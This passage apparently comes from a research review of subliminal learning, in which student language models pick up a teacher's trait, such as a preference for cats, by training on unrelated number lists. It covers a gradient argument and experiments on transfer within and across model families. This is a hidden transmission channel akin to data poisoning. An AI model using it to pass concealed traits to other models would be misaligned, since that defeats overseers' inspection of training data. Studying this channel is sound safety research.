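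But when Chang and colleagues first rotated one model's activations to match the other's, the borrowed direction had, on average, 90% of the effect of the model's own direction, compared with 4% when they fitted the rotation to mismatched prompts. A direction borrowed from another model from the same pretraining run worked without rotation. This is roughly what the derivation predicts for two networks with similar mechanisms in different coordinates. However, the size of the effect did not closely follow how well the rotated directions matched, so the experiment doesn't show that the mechanisms are the same.

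### Subliminal learning

Models with the same weights can also influence each other through training data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can acquire a trait from a teacher by training on data that seem unrelated to the trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the standard experiment. A teacher told to be obsessed with cats continues lists of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those numbers then names cats as its favourite animal more often, although cats never appear in the data.

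Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Transfer through numbers largely required the teacher and student to share a base model, the pretrained model from which fine-tuning began. The researchers explained this requirement with an argument about gradients.

Let θ₀ be the shared weights and θ₀ + Δ the teacher's weights after it has acquired the trait. The student starts at θ₀ and learns to match the teacher's outputs on some unrelated input. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs for this input respond to each weight at θ₀. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. One gradient step on half the squared difference, with learning rate η, changes the student's weights by

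$$\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$$

The dot product of this change with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the subject of the input, as long as the change in the teacher's weights affects its outputs for that input. If the teacher acquired its trait through a small gradient step on some loss, the student's step also lowers that loss.

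For example, suppose a network has two weights and J = (1, 1). A teacher displacement of (0.3, 0.1) changes the output by 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the student's weights change by (0.04, 0.04), which has a positive dot product with the teacher's displacement.

A student with different starting weights has its own response matrix Jₛ. The part of its step caused by the teacher's new trait is ηJₛᵀJΔ, and the dot product with Δ becomes

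$$\eta\,(J_s\Delta)\cdot(J\Delta)$$

This can be positive or negative. With Jₛ = (−1, 1) in the example, the student moves by (−0.04, 0.04), partly away from the teacher's displacement. The teacher's displacement may not represent the same trait in the student, because the neurons that learned the trait in the teacher may have other roles in the student. The student also has to learn every other difference between the two models' outputs.

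### How far the gradient argument reaches

The guarantee applies near the shared starting weights. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it covers the student's first step but doesn't ensure that later steps keep pointing towards the teacher once the teacher has moved far from those weights.

In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) study a simpler version of the effect with handwritten digits. The teacher learns to classify digits with ten of its outputs, while its extra outputs receive no training. The student then learns to match only the extra outputs, using images of random noise. It classifies real digits better than chance, even though it was never trained on any. In their experiments, this worked only when the teacher and student started from the same weights.

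Their analysis explains how the skill can pass through outputs that have nothing to do with digits. Training on the digits changes the hidden layers that both sets of outputs share, so the extra outputs partly reflect those changes. With too few extra outputs, much of the information is lost. Li and colleagues caution that the distance between teacher and student doesn't directly show how training one set of outputs affects the other. Their strongest guarantee also assumes that the teacher took just one training step.

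The argument applies directly only when teacher and student are fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. Starting pretraining from the same random weights isn't enough, because fine-tuning begins from the weights at the end of pretraining, and by then the two models may have moved far apart.

### Transfer between different models

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a trait passes from teacher to student only if both start from the same weights, unless training on similar data would give them similar internal structures anyway. In tests across model families, transfer is weak or absent. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the hidden trait is an ability to count letters, and students train on the teacher's answers to other questions. Students with the teacher's base model gained 16.8 percentage points in one set-up and 32.5 in another. A student with a different base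 model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, although direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a small effect between model families. The researchers trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings, and the Llama student did so in a few per cent. Before training, the Llama model had not named cats in any of 1,000 answers. Each setting had one seed, but smaller experiments with two seeds showed the same gap.

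Tang and colleagues ran a more controlled test with the Pythia and DataDecide models, using their replacements for the mislabelled Pythia models. They gave teachers a preference for an animal, had them write numbers, and trained students on those numbers. Control students were trained on numbers from teachers without the preference. The table gives the share of students that assigned the animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median increase in probability among those students.

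| Teacher and student | Share above every control | Median increase among these |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia: same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia: different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| DataDecide: same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| DataDecide: same starting weights, different dataset | 37% | 2.1 points |
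| DataDecide: different starting weights, same dataset | 48% | 3.4 points |
| DataDecide: both different | 37% | 2.5 points |

In every condition, preferences passed between models more often than chance would explain. They also passed between Pythia models of different sizes, and between Pythia and DataDecide models, so transfer doesn't require a shared starting point. This doesn't refute the gradient argument, which gives a condition under which transfer should occur but doesn't rule out transfer by other means.

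Transfer was still much stronger within one model. Starting pretraining from the same random weights seemed to increase transfer between Pythia models, but not between DataDecide models, where those that shared a dataset showed more transfer than those that shared starting weights. The medians leave out students that didn't beat every control, so the typical effect between different models was smaller than the table suggests. Some of the strongest cross-model results in Pythia came from long training that made the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

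The follow-ups also differ on what type of training is required. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in three larger models when all their weights were trained, or when the optimiser was plain SGD. It concludes that the effect appears most readily with LoRA adapters and an optimiser such as Adam. But Tang and colleagues obtained transfer in Pythia-160M with plain SGD and all weights trained, although SGD needed a much higher learning rate. The effect therefore doesn't require adapters, though they may make it easier to produce.

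### What can pass without shared weights

A student may not need the teacher's coordinates if the data contain a simple statistical signal. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in their training data with random draws weighted by how often the teacher had started a list with each number, which removed any pattern in their order. When teacher and student were the same model, the new lists still produced 40 to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5 to 36% in DataDecide models. Number frequencies are available to any student, so they could explain some of the transfer between different models, though this experiment didn't test such pairs.

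Students can also learn from a teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which contain much more information than the numbers alone. Tang and colleagues had students write ordinary text and match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. With this method, preferences passed between models with different starting weights about as well as within one model. They also passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, which had up to 6.9 billion weights.

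Much of this transfer relied on fairly obvious clues. The training text didn't mention the animal, but the teacher's probabilities could still favour its name. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing animal names greatly reduced transfer within Pythia-160M and left almost none from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M. Shared weights may therefore matter more when the data contain no direct clues.

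Tang and colleagues also paired teachers and students from different points in a single pretraining run. Teachers made from Pythia-160M at step 85,000 had a stronger effect on later versions of the model than on the version at step 85,000 itself, so closeness in parameter space does not by itself determine how much a teacher passes on. Some versions were also much better at learning the preference than others. Two scores for each version, one for how well it taught and one for how well it learned, explained about 95 to 98% of the variation when combined with a correction for how close together the versions were in training.
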